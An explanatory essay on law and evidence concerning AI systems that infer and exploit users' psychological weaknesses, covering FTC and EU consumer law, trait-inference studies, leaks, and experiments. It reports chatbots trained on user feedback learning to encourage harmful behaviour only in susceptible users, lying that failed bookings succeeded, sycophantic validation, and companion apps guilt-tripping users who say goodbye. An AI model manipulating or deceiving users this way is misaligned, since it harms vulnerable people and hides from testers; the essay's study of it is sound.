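# Regulating AI systems that model users' psychological vulnerabilities

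## How a system models a weakness, and the older consumer-law tests

Companies that sell, advertise or provide services online use software to predict how each customer will respond. The software may estimate that a person is impulsive, lonely, in distress or prone to addiction, and the company may use that estimate to choose what to offer, when and at what price, or to keep the person looking at the screen. An inferred vulnerability is a system's estimate that a person is unusually susceptible to some kind of influence, whether or not the system labels it as a vulnerability. Exploitation means using that estimate to get the person to make a decision that harms them and that they probably would not otherwise make.

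No single statute covers the subject in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States. Regulators and courts apply consumer law, data protection law, platform rules and gambling law. The EU has added an AI Act, and some US states have added laws on chatbots. Consumer law is the oldest of these, and much of the later law uses its terms.

A hypothetical shopping app for adults logs when each user browses, how many seconds they take to buy a product after seeing it, what they return and how often they abandon a full basket. Every night, a model turns the log into an impulsivity score from 0 to 100. Users who score below 80 get a discount by email in the morning, valid for a week. Users who score 80 or above get the same discount on their phones after eleven at night, with a ten-minute countdown and a reminder just before it runs out. The countdown is real, and nothing in the messages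 is false. Some recipients buy things they cannot afford and do not use.

This process has four stages: collecting behaviour, inferring a trait, acting on the inference, and causing harm. Data protection law mainly covers the first two. Consumer law barely covers them, so a consumer regulator could do very little about a company that computed the score but never used it. The EU's consumer rules begin to apply when the company sends the late-night offer, while the American test depends on whether the offer causes injury or is likely to.

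### What the score is trying to measure

Psychologists have no single test for impulsivity. One standard measure is delay discounting, the rate at which a reward loses value for a person as it moves into the future. The usual formula is

V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the amount of money, D the delay, V what the delayed money is worth to the person today, and k the person's discount rate. A researcher offers a string of choices between less money now and more later, finds the point at which the person is indifferent, and solves for k. Consider $100 due in 30 days. For someone with a k of 0.01 per day it is worth 100/1.3 today, about $77. For someone with a k of 0.1 it is worth 100/4, or $25. Offer each of them $50 on the spot instead, and the patient one waits while the impulsive one takes the cash.

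The formula also predicts that the same impulsive person will change their mind if both options are delayed by 60 days. The choice is then between $50 in 60 days, which they value at about $7, and $100 in 90 days, which they value at about $10, so they prefer to wait. Sellers can therefore profit from timing, because a customer who would sensibly decline an offer planned for next month may accept the same offer when the goods are available immediately.

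Response-inhibition tasks measure the ability to stop an action already under way. In the stop-signal task, a person presses a key whenever an arrow appears, except when a tone follows the arrow. The computer varies the gap between arrow and tone until the person fails to stop about half the time. If the person presses the key 500 milliseconds after the arrow on average, and the gap averages 250 milliseconds, then stopping takes roughly 250 milliseconds, with longer stopping times indicating weaker control.

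People's results on the two kinds of task correlate only weakly, so "impulsive" is an imprecise term even in the laboratory. The shopping app estimates impulsivity from purchase records, without running either task, and a high score might reflect a steep discount rate, poor inhibition, night shifts or a new baby.

A weakness can be a lasting trait or a temporary state, and the difference matters legally because EU law has one provision that fits traits and another that fits states. Discount rates are fairly stable over months, so they behave like a trait. But fatigue, grief or money trouble can also make a careful person easy to sell to for an evening or a year. A system with recent data can detect the change in behaviour without any record of its cause, and the company has to act on it before the state passes.

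### Systems that never name the weakness

An engineer who opens the app's database can see the score in a column headed "impulsivity". Many commercial systems have no such column. A company can train a model to maximise sales or time spent by trying different offers on different users, recording what they do, and adjusting the model towards whatever worked. If people who browse at one in the morning after returning several orders tend to buy when they get a third message, training will make the model more likely to send them one. The model then treats susceptible people differently, although nobody designed it to find them and no part of it has a label that a lawyer would recognise.

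When a system converses with users and remembers them, its effect is harder to trace to a single moment. Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025), in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, reported on a workshop about such systems with 13 academics, regulators and civil-society specialists. The participants were concerned that the risks build up over sustained use, whereas most assessments take place before release or at fixed intervals. The workshop collected opinions from a small group of experts, most of them already focused on AI's risks, and did not measure harm. Even so, a test on launch day cannot show how a system treats someone it has adapted to for six months.

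Under consumer law, labelled and unlabelled systems differ mostly in how a regulator can prove its case. A stored score is good evidence of what a company knew and whom it was targeting. Without one, a regulator has to compare how the system treats people who differ in susceptibility, and needs an independent way to tell who is more susceptible.

### Why an inaccurate model can still pay

Suppose the shopping app has 1,000,000 users and 2% of them, or 20,000, are compulsive buyers, people who cannot control their buying and are harmed by it. The model has 80% sensitivity, meaning it flags 80% of the compulsive buyers, and 95% specificity, meaning it correctly leaves 95% of other users unflagged. It therefore flags 16,000 compulsive buyers and misses 4,000. It also flags 5% of the other 980,000 users, or 49,000 people. Only about 25% of the 65,000 people it flags are compulsive buyers.

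A clinician could not diagnose anyone on that basis, but a seller can still profit from it. Suppose each late-night message costs the company 5 cents, mostly because a few recipients get annoyed and leave, and brings in $6 of extra profit from a compulsive buyer and nothing from anyone else. Messaging the 65,000 flagged users costs $3,250 and earns $96,000, for a gain of $92,750. Messaging all one million users costs $50,000 and earns $120,000, for a gain of $70,000. Three out of four flagged users are not compulsive buyers, but targeting is still more profitable because a flagged user is about twelve times as likely as a random user to be one, and a message to the wrong person costs only 5 cents.

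A company therefore cannot defend itself by pointing to its model's error rate. Its profits also don't prove that the model accurately infers users' psychological vulnerabilities. The experiments of 2013 to 2026 address how well real systems do this.

### The American unfairness test

Section 45 of the U.S. Code's *Title 15* (2018) bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In the 1970s, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban, used its power over "unfair" practices against whatever it believed offended public policy. Congress objected, and the FTC retreated. In a letter to two senators, the FTC (1980) put consumer injury at the centre and promised never to rest a case on unethical conduct alone. These principles became the basis of the modern test, and Congress wrote them into statute in 1994. The FTC (2003) later described its use of the power in the 1970s as a misuse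 of its authority.

Under this unfairness test, the injury must be substantial, consumers must have had no reasonable way to avoid it, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it.

Substantial injury is usually financial. A small loss spread over many people can qualify, which makes the test easier to apply to mass-market software. Emotional harm ordinarily does not qualify, except perhaps in an extreme case where someone can also show tangible injury. This limits the test's use against a system that exploits loneliness, since the harm may be mostly lost time and a worse state of mind.

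In judging avoidability, the FTC assumes by default that buyers look after themselves. It steps in when a seller "unreasonably creates or takes advantage of an obstacle" to free choice. One example is a repairman who takes a home appliance apart and will not reassemble it until the owner signs a service contract. Another, much closer to inferred vulnerability, is a seller who exerts undue influence over "highly susceptible classes of purchasers", such as by promoting fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients. But the FTC limits this second example considerably in a footnote. The cancer case was mainly about deception, and because undue influence is hard to define, the FTC confined its use of the idea to "substantial coercive-like practices and significant consumer injury".

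Weighing a practice's benefits involves considering its price and convenience and the burdens of a remedy, including paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate.

The FTC could win a case against the shopping app under this test, but it would be difficult. Thousands of people losing money on unwanted goods is a substantial injury. The discount is a benefit, but low scorers get it without a countdown, so the late-night timing gives buyers very little. The company would argue that buyers could have avoided the injury, since anyone can put down a phone. The FTC's best answer would be that the company used the score to measure an obstacle to free choice and sent its offers to the people who had it. Even if the FTC won, the first consequence would probably be an order to stop, because civil penalties under the section apply mainly to breaking a final order or knowingly breaking a rule.

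### The European directive of 2005

The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) covers dealings between traders and consumers. Unlike the American test, it lets national authorities stop a practice because it is likely to affect consumers' decisions, without proving actual loss, intention or negligence. The European Commission's plan for a Digital Fairness Act grew out of a 2024 review of this Directive and two other EU consumer laws.

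An annex to the Directive lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, and only legislators can add to it. The Directive also has rules against misleading and aggressive practices, and a general clause for everything else. Under the general clause, a practice is unfair if it is contrary to professional diligence and causes or is likely to cause material distortion. Professional diligence is roughly the skill and care expected under honest practice or good faith. Material distortion means impairing a person's ability to decide so much that they take a decision they would not otherwise take. That decision can be a purchase, but it can also concern how and on what terms to buy, whether to keep a product, or whether to do nothing.

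The relevant decision is usually that of the average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". The average consumer is a legal construct, expressly not a statistical one. Judges decide for themselves how a typical person would react, and survey results do not settle the matter. Where a trader directs a practice at a particular group, the benchmark is the average member of that group.

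The Directive separately protects vulnerable consumers. If a practice is likely to distort only the behaviour of a "clearly identifiable" group who are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader could reasonably foresee this, the authority judges the practice by its effect on the average member of that group. The listed causes are mostly lasting traits, so they do not obviously cover a bereaved or exhausted adult. However, *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (Busch, Fletcher and Ledger, 2026) notes that the Commission treats the list as open-ended.

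Personalised targeting complicates the group standard. In the invented example, the company addresses 65,000 flagged users, and the average member of that group is not a compulsive buyer. Under a literal reading of the standard, the effect on the 16,000 users most at risk could be judged by the reactions of the other 49,000. An authority would do better to define the group as compulsive buyers and argue that the company could foresee the effect on them. That is rather easy to argue when the model was built to find impulsive customers.

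The rules on aggressive practices cover temporary vulnerabilities. A practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair a person's freedom of choice, and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure, with or without a threat of force. Authorities must consider, among other factors, the practice's timing and persistence, and whether the trader exploited a specific misfortune, grave enough to impair judgement, "of which the trader is aware". Grief or sudden debt could qualify. The drafters had no reason in 2005 to consider whether a company is "aware" of a misfortune that its model has only estimated, or has responded to without estimating anything.

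### Compass Banca and the place of cognitive bias

Critics objected for years that the law's average consumer was more rational than real people are. The objection reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in a case about an Italian lender, Compass Banca. Between 2015 and 2018 the bank offered people taking out personal loans an optional insurance policy against risks with no necessary link to the loan, and customers signed both contracts together. Italy's competition authority thought the presentation made the insurance look compulsory, an example of framing, in which the way a choice is presented changes what people choose. It wanted seven days between the two signatures. The bank refused, offering instead to contact customers after a week and to cover the premium until then. The authority fined it €4.7 million for an aggressive practice. On appeal, Italy's highest administrative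 court asked the CJEU whether the definition of the average consumer should reflect research on bounded rationality, the theory that people decide with limited attention, memory and information.

In *Compass Banca* (2024), the CJEU kept the old definition of the average consumer but loosened it slightly. It held that a reasonably attentive person can still be subject to cognitive bias, and that national courts may take this into account. But the risk of bias is not enough on its own. There must be proof that, in the particular circumstances, the practice would sway a reasonably well-informed and attentive person enough to materially distort their behaviour.

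The CJEU set a stricter test for aggressive practices. Presenting two offers together is not undue influence, even if it produces a framing bias, because undue influence requires some pressure on the consumer's will. The practice might still be misleading, and the CJEU left that question to the Italian court. An authority that found the practice unfair could impose a cooling-off period, provided no less intrusive measure would work equally well.

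The Court's adviser, Emiliou (2024), had gone further in *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 25 April 2024*, suggesting that the average consumer might be unable to decide rationally about a product that people tend to buy "compulsively or while under emotional stress". The judges cited that passage for its general point that realistic considerations count, but did not repeat the example. If they had, the ruling would bear much more directly on systems that seek out stress and compulsion.

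Commentators disagree about how much the ruling changed. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, call it a cautious update with a high threshold of proof, and expect national courts to diverge over what counts as duly established. Busch and colleagues think it shows that the concept of the average consumer is flexible enough to need no fundamental revision. The blog commentary *Who is the average consumer?* (2024) argues, it seems rightly, that judges ultimately decide how much protection people ought to have, and that better behavioural data cannot settle that question. For example, a company's records might show that a countdown changed the decisions of 30% of recipients, but no rule specifies whether 30% is enough.

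For the shopping app, the general clause looks more promising than the rules on aggressive practices. Choosing people by their weakness and then hurrying them is hard to reconcile with good faith. The countdown, the late hour and the reminder might together amount to pressure, but after *Compass Banca* an authority could not rely on that argument. To prove material distortion, the authority would want to compare high scorers who got the countdown with high scorers who got the morning email. The company could run that experiment in a week, but the authority would need the company's data to make the comparison.

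### The idea that anyone can be vulnerable

Ryan Calo, an American law professor, described this kind of selling in "Digital Market Manipulation" (2014). He built on the work of Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar, who argued in 1999 that competition pushes sellers to exploit buyers' predictable errors. They were describing biases that most people share, such as the one that makes $9.99 seem more than a cent cheaper than $10. Calo argued that a company which deals with customers through a screen, and records what they do, can look for each customer's own errors and learn when that person is less guarded. This kind of personalisation undermines the assumption that exploitable people are a small and recognisable minority, because most people are vulnerable at some time and the company can look for that time.

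The main objection is that ordinary selling works the same way. Good shop assistants have always fitted their pitch to the customer, and a rule against effective influence would cover most advertising. The Directive's drafters faced the same problem and did not restrict incentives that affect behaviour "without impairing the consumer's ability to make an informed decision". Calo replied that combining personalisation with systematic, large-scale testing was new. That is persuasive as a description but less helpful to a judge, because a harmless recommendation engine also personalises and tests at scale. It differs from a harmful system in what the company is optimising for and who loses as a result.

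Natali Helberger and colleagues applied the idea to EU law, calling it digital vulnerability, notably in a 2022 article on choice architectures, the designed settings in which people make decisions online. They argue that vulnerability lies in the relationship between trader and user, and that any user can be vulnerable. The trader holds the data, designs the interface and can keep adjusting it until something works, while the user sees one version and does not know what the others were. Hinrichs and De Hert point out that the *Compass Banca* judges did not adopt this view.

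Busch and colleagues object that if everyone online is a vulnerable consumer, the category loses its legal use, because the Directive gives a group special protection by comparing it with the average consumer. They would instead have courts consider a person's situation when applying the average-consumer test. Apple, Temu and TikTok were among the companies that supported their project, but the objection rests on how the Directive works and does not depend on who funded it. They also recommend a ban on personalised advertising that exploits a consumer's specific vulnerabilities, including temporary ones.

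Supporters of digital vulnerability can avoid much of the objection by using the concept to define a seller's duty without changing the classes of buyer. Albert, Sax and Helberger, in *Digital Fairness Act*, propose that exploiting digital vulnerability should count as a breach of professional diligence, and that traders should have to show that their designs do not exploit it. Reversing the burden would address the problem of proof that *Compass Banca* left with the authorities, since the company has the data, but it would also require companies to prove a negative. A business whose model stores no impulsivity score would have to find out which of its customers are impulsive to show that it does not exploit them.

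## 2013 to 2026: Evidence that weaknesses can be inferred and used

People debating these systems often conflate three claims: that software can infer psychological traits from ordinary data, that acting on those inferences changes what people do, and that commercial systems do this to real customers. The evidence for the first claim is good, though the inferences are less accurate than headlines suggested. The evidence for the second is mixed. Outsiders know about commercial systems mostly through leaks, prosecutions and tests by researchers, because companies rarely publish their own experiments.

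### Reading traits from Facebook likes

In the early 2010s, Facebook "likes" were public by default, so anyone could collect them. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used the likes of 58,466 American volunteers, many of whom had also filled in a personality questionnaire through a Facebook app. They built a table with one row per user and one column for each of 55,814 likes, compressed the columns into 100 underlying patterns, and used regression to predict traits from the patterns. They tested the predictions on users whose data had not been used to fit the regression.

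The predictions correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.43 for openness to experience and 0.40 for extraversion, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlations for the other personality traits and life satisfaction were between 0.17 and 0.30. The model also predicted whether people drank, smoked or took drugs. Given one user who did and one who did not, it correctly identified which was which 65% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The results for substance use came from much smaller groups, of 856 to 1,211 people.

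A correlation of 0.3 is weak for judging an individual but still useful for ranking a large group. If a trait and its prediction both follow a bell curve, the tenth of users with the highest predicted scores will include about 22% of those truly in the top tenth, compared with 10% under random selection. A seller may find this good enough even though most of the people selected are the wrong ones, as in the shopping-app example on base rates.

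Life satisfaction was among the hardest things to predict, perhaps because likes accumulate over years while moods come and go. This matters because people are often most exploitable in a temporary state. Later researchers used data that change faster. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) describes a study in which Balliu and colleagues used passively collected smartphone data to predict how the severity of a person's depression rose and fell. Money trouble may also be detectable. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from likes and status updates, with a correlation of up to 0.43.

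The 2013 accuracy figures have held up reasonably well. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* summarises a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues that found average correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 for the five standard personality traits. The correlation was 0.33 for neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset, and 0.35 for conscientiousness, which impulsive people tend to lack. Neither trait is the same as a weakness. Most of this research also measures accuracy against questionnaires that volunteers fill in about themselves, so mistakes and concealment in their answers affect the results.

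### Adverts matched to personality

In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues tested on Facebook whether predicting people's personality traits could change sales. Facebook did not let advertisers target personality, so the researchers targeted people by a single like associated with a trait. Liking "Stargate" suggested an introvert, and liking "Making People Laugh" an extravert.

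Their largest campaign, for a British beauty retailer, reached 3.13 million women over seven days. Each audience saw some adverts written for introverts and some for extraverts. Women who saw an advert that matched their presumed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy as those who saw a mismatched one. With 390 purchases in all, that is about one extra purchase for every 19,000 women shown a matched advert instead of a mismatched one. Matching had no effect on clicks.

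A second campaign, for a crossword app, reached 84,176 people and made installation 1.31 times as likely. Nearly all of the gain was among people low in openness. In a third campaign, for a puzzle game, an advert written for introverts did slightly better than the company's usual one.

The traits here were extraversion and openness, and the products were harmless. Matz and colleagues warned that someone could use the same method to show casino adverts to people with traits linked to problem gambling, but they did not test anything like that.

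Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson, who study advertising experiments, objected in 2018 that Facebook had not assigned users to adverts at random. An advertiser picks an audience, but the platform's software selects who in it sees each advert, favouring people it predicts will respond. The matched adverts might therefore have reached people who were already more likely to buy. Matz's team replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results.

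The problem is general, and it remained six years later. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, show that platforms' own tools for comparing adverts deliver each advert to a different mix of people, in ways the advertiser cannot see, and that this can reverse the result. Suppose advert A sells to 2.2% of keen shoppers and 0.4% of indifferent ones, while advert B sells to 2.0% and 0.2%. A does better with both groups. But if the platform shows A to an audience that is 20% keen and B to one that is 60% keen, A sells to 0.76% of its viewers and B to 1.28%, and the advertiser concludes that B is better.

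The crossed design of the beauty campaign makes a complete reversal less likely there, since each advert did better with its intended audience. But the 1.54 is an estimate of the combined effect of the matched wording and Facebook's delivery software. That combined effect may be more relevant to a regulator, because users encounter both at once, but it is a poor guide to how much the psychological matching contributed.

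### Leaks, elections and lists for sale

In May 2017 *The Australian* reported on a leaked Facebook document that two of the company's executives in Australia had prepared for a large bank. According to the newspaper, the document described how Facebook could work out from posts, photos and interactions when young people felt "stressed", "defeated", "anxious" or "useless". It covered 6.4 million users in Australia and New Zealand, some as young as 14. Facebook replied that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state. It said the analysis used anonymous and aggregated data, was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and had never been used to target adverts.

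Facebook did not dispute the inference in its reply, so the document is fair evidence that the company could estimate young people's moods, at least in aggregate, and that someone there thought an advertiser would want to know them. It does not show that any teenager saw an advert because of their mood. But Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that the company had let advertisers reach teenagers at moments when they felt worthless. Meta, Facebook's parent company, called her testimony false. Courts have since made public internal documents, some of which concern what platforms knew about young users.

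Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, made psychological targeting famous. It obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, most of them only because a Facebook friend had taken a personality quiz, and promised campaigns that it could tailor messages to each voter's personality. Its clients in the 2016 US election included Ted Cruz and then Donald Trump.

There are good reasons to doubt that Cambridge Analytica's psychological targeting worked. Facebook likes predict personality only moderately well, and a vote for president is harder to shift than the choice of a crossword app. Trump's campaign staff said they had relied on the Republican Party's voter data instead. In 2020, after a long investigation, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner, reported that the company had mostly used well-known methods and that some of its own staff doubted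 the accuracy of its models. Nobody has produced a controlled test of its messages.

*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) finds that online adverts aimed at discouraging particular groups from voting probably lowered turnout, and argues that researchers miss such effects when they average over everyone. But the campaigns targeted groups, which does not require a model of anyone's personality.

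Data brokers, which collect personal information and sell it to advertisers, have explicitly grouped people by financial and psychological vulnerability. A US Senate committee's staff report in 2013 listed consumer segments with names such as "Rural and Barely Making It" and "Credit Crunched: City Families". In 2023 the news site The Markup analysed a catalogue of about 650,000 segments from Xandr, an advertising marketplace that Microsoft owned, and found one for people prone to depression. The same year Joanne Kim, a researcher at Duke University, approached 37 brokers for data on Americans' mental health, and 11 were willing and able to sell it.

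The name of a segment proves that somebody offered it for sale, but it is little evidence of who is in it. Nico Neumann, Catherine Tucker and Timothy Whitfield tested brokers' audiences in Australia in 2019 and found that they identified men correctly only about 42% of the time, worse than a coin toss. A list of people "prone to depression" is unlikely to be more accurate.

Some lists were good enough for fraudsters to use, however. In 2021 the marketing company Epsilon agreed to pay $150 million to settle a criminal case with the US Department of Justice. For years, some of its employees had sold lists of consumers to clients they knew were running mail frauds, such as false sweepstakes and bogus psychics, many of which preyed on older people. The company used models of past responses to find the people most likely to answer the next letter, so it did not need data that labelled anyone as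 gullible. This is about the clearest known case of a business inferring susceptibility, acting on it and causing people to lose money. But fraud is illegal however the victims are chosen, and the case did not establish how much more they lost because of the modelling.

### Machines that learn to steer people

Epsilon's models found likely victims, while people wrote the letters. In a laboratory study, *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used software both to predict people's choices and to influence them. They first trained a neural network on records of people doing a simple task, so that it could predict what a person would choose next. They then trained a second program, the adversary, by running it against this network many thousands of times and rewarding it whenever the network made the choice the adversary was meant to bring about.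 After this training, they tested the adversary on people.

In the first task, people chose repeatedly between two squares on a screen, and a smiley face appeared when the chosen square carried a reward. The adversary set which squares would carry rewards before each choice, aiming to get people to prefer one square, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not simply give the target more. The 157 participants, recruited online, still chose the target 70% of the time.

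Simulations suggest that the adversary steered people by placing rewards on the target square when they were likely to choose it. Once they were choosing it habitually, it used up the other square's rewards in rounds when they were unlikely to choose that square. If they switched, it briefly rewarded the target more often. Every smiley face was genuine, as the shopping app's countdown is, and both squares were assigned the same number of rewards. The tactics also depended on a realistic model of human choice. An adversary trained against a textbook learning algorithm got the artificial person to choose the target only 58% of the time.

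Another task, like the stop-signal task, tested response inhibition. People pressed a key whenever a common shape appeared and had to refrain when a rare one did. The adversary could only change the order of the shapes. It moved more of the rare ones towards the end, when people's attention was slipping. The 139 people who got its order made 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with a random order. The adversary received no information about the individual it was playing and exploited a lapse common to nearly everyone, so the extra errors were not due to personal profiling.

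In the third task, people played a ten-round investment game. In each round they could hand over some of their money, the experimenters tripled it, and the adversary decided how much to give back. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments once people trusted it. The technique can also serve other goals. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary to equalise the two players' earnings, and it narrowed the gap.

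These were short games for small sums, and the 70% figure is measured against an assumed even split, not a comparison group. They do show that software can steer people without lying to them and without using any concept of a trait. Later work uses a related approach to help people. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes software that learned which kind of AI assistance to offer and when, taking into account how much each person enjoys thinking hard. People made more accurate decisions with it than with assistance that did not adapt. A ban on modelling such differences would also have prohibited this software.

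Chatbots can learn in a similar way from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a kind of therapist, and users talked about temptations such as drug use. Most users rated the chatbot highly for sound advice, but a few, whose backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, did so when it encouraged them to give in.

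When only 2% of users were of this susceptible kind, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while still giving everyone else sensible advice. Nobody had programmed it to look for susceptible users. Training favoured telling the two groups apart, because encouraging everyone would have annoyed the other 98%, and giving everyone sensible advice would have lost good ratings from the 2%. The result held when the users' backgrounds did not describe them as gullible, so the chatbot could pick up on other cues.

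The safeguards did not work well. Mixing in ordinary safety training data, up to three quarters of the total, made little difference to the behaviour. Williams and colleagues also had a second model veto harmful conversations before the chatbot trained on them, which helped in some settings. In another setting, a chatbot had learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through. The veto stopped this lie, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. The chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users would have seemed normal to a tester posing as an ordinary customer, and it scored the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

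All of these results come from simulated conversations of one or two exchanges, with models that were small even by 2024 standards. The researchers argue that the incentive comes from the feedback, so better training methods would make the problem worse. That seems right about the incentive, but a simulation cannot show how many real users reward a chatbot for harming them, or how clearly their messages identify them.

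Something resembling part of the experiment happened in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had become sycophantic. OpenAI said the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. It also said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had helped weaken the signal that previously kept sycophancy in check. Its tests before release had looked good. The update shows that training on user feedback can push a product used by hundreds of millions of people towards sycophancy, but there is no public evidence that the model treated susceptible users differently from others.

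In 2025, Batu El and James Zou reported a related effect with a different goal. When they trained language models to win over simulated shoppers, sales rose by about 6% and deceptive claims by 14%. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues studied how existing models respond to people in trouble. They generated 2,160 variations on 18 reported cases in which a chatbot had contributed to serious harm, such as a suicide or a psychotic episode, and ran each with four models, including GPT-5. Another model graded the replies and judged that 37% made matters worse. This is not an estimate for ordinary use, because the scenarios were based on cases of serious harm and the grader saw each reply without the conversation before it. The study also did not test whether the models tailored their replies to a weakness. A chatbot can harm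 a vulnerable person by failing to notice that they are vulnerable, and a rule against inferring vulnerability could make that failure more common.

### Inference in conversation, and the long goodbye

Kosinski and colleagues needed tens of thousands of completed questionnaires to train their model, but a general-purpose language model can infer personality without any. Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz gave Facebook users' status updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and asked for personality scores. Horiuchi reports that the average correlation with the users' own questionnaires was 0.29, ranging from 0.22 to 0.33 across the five traits. This is no more accurate than the older methods, but it is far cheaper, and a company that could never have collected its own training data can now infer personality in an afternoon.

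A system can learn more about a user in live conversation because it can ask questions. Peters, Matz and Moran Cerf tested this in 2024 with a chatbot built on GPT-4. When they instructed it to draw out information about personality, the average correlation rose to 0.44. It was 0.22 when the instructions put more weight on natural conversation, and 0.12 when the chatbot behaved like an ordinary helpful assistant. People who talked to the first version, which assessed them without saying so, found the conversation as natural and pleasant as people who talked to the second. Users therefore cannot readily tell the difference. Accuracy depends a great deal on what the company tells the chatbot to do, so a regulator could learn a lot from the instructions alone.

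The best evidence of what chatbots already do with people's emotions concerns companion chatbots, which are built or used for continuing emotional or social contact. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School (2025) analysed 1,200 user farewells across six popular apps. On average, about 37% of the replies to these farewells from five of the apps used emotional pressure, such as guilt, a hint that the user was about to miss something, or a suggestion that the user could not leave. The sixth, a wellbeing app, did none of this.

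The researchers then reproduced the tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. Some manipulative replies led to up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye as a neutral reply. People stayed out of curiosity, or because they were angry and wanted to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves. Some tactics also made people more inclined to quit the app, so a company that tracked only minutes of use would misjudge its own interests.

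Deployed products therefore put pressure on people at a sensitive moment, and the pressure works, at least for a few minutes. It is unknown whether the apps push harder on lonely users. A guilt-tripping reply sent to everyone may hurt lonely people most, even if the app has inferred nothing about them.

### Does tailoring beat a good generic message?

By 2026 there was little doubt that AI can persuade people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems changed more minds than champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The same year, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla reported that covert persuasion by a chatbot had a much smaller effect than open persuasion. In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy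 whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

The two results are compatible because a chatbot that argues openly can spend the whole conversation on its case, whereas a covert one has to wait for the subject to come up and then be brief. This is somewhat reassuring about secret political influence, but less so about selling, because a shop doesn't need to change anyone's convictions, only to get someone who already half wants a product to buy it right away.

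Neither headline result shows how much personalisation adds. Other experiments do, and they mostly find that it adds little. In a 2024 study, Hackenburg and Helen Margetts gave 8,587 people political messages written by GPT-4, and the messages tailored to the reader's characteristics were not significantly more persuasive than the best general ones. A much larger experiment by Hackenburg's team, published in *Science* in 2025, covered nearly 77,000 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Personalising the conversation raised persuasion by less than one percentage point on average. Training a model to persuade, and having it fill the conversation with factual claims, raised it far more.

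Other studies, however, have found that messages tailored to the recipient are more persuasive. In a 2025 study, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. GPT-4 did about as well as the humans when it had no information about its opponent. When it was given their age, sex, education, politics and a few other facts, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates that had a winner. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) found that political adverts worded to suit the reader's level of openness kept their advantage even when people saw a pop-up warning that the advert might be targeting them. If that holds for shopping, telling customers that a late-night offer was targeted at them would protect few of them.

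On balance, a seller with a strong general message gains little on average by adapting it to personality or demographics. These experiments do not show that tailoring to weaknesses is harmless, because they varied the wording of an argument, while the shopping app varies when it contacts users and how hard it pushes them. They also recruited broad samples of adults, few of whom were compulsive buyers, bereaved, or in debt.

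An average can hide an effect on such a small group. Suppose that half of all people accept some offer, and that a tailored version raises acceptance by 10 percentage points among the 2% who are susceptible and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect is then 0.2 points. By the usual statistical standards, an experimenter would need about 980,000 people in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting it. If the experiment included only susceptible people, about 390 in each group would be enough. An experiment on 77,000 people can therefore measure the average value of personalisation very well but provide almost no evidence about exploitation.

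### The experiment nobody has published

No published field experiment shows that people lose more because a company tailored its conduct to a weakness it had inferred in them. The beauty campaign measured extra sales, but the products weren't harmful and the buyers had no known weakness. Dezfouli and colleagues measured how people's choices could be steered, but only in games. The fraud victims on Epsilon's lists lost money, but there was no comparison group. Betting companies' profiling of gamblers, which litigation has partly exposed, comes closest to providing this evidence.

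A proper test would measure susceptibility independently of the company's own score, for example with a clinical questionnaire. It would randomly assign both susceptible and less susceptible customers to the tailored treatment or a standard one, then follow them for months to see what they spent and returned, whether they borrowed, and whether they were glad of the purchase. If the gap in outcomes between the treatments were wider for susceptible people, the tailoring would have caused the extra loss.

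University researchers could hardly get permission to run the harmful half of this experiment. They could instead switch off a company's existing tailoring for a random half of its customers and compare the two groups. Companies often run this kind of holdout test to measure profit, so their records may already contain the data needed to settle the question, though they have strong reasons not to analyze it for harm.

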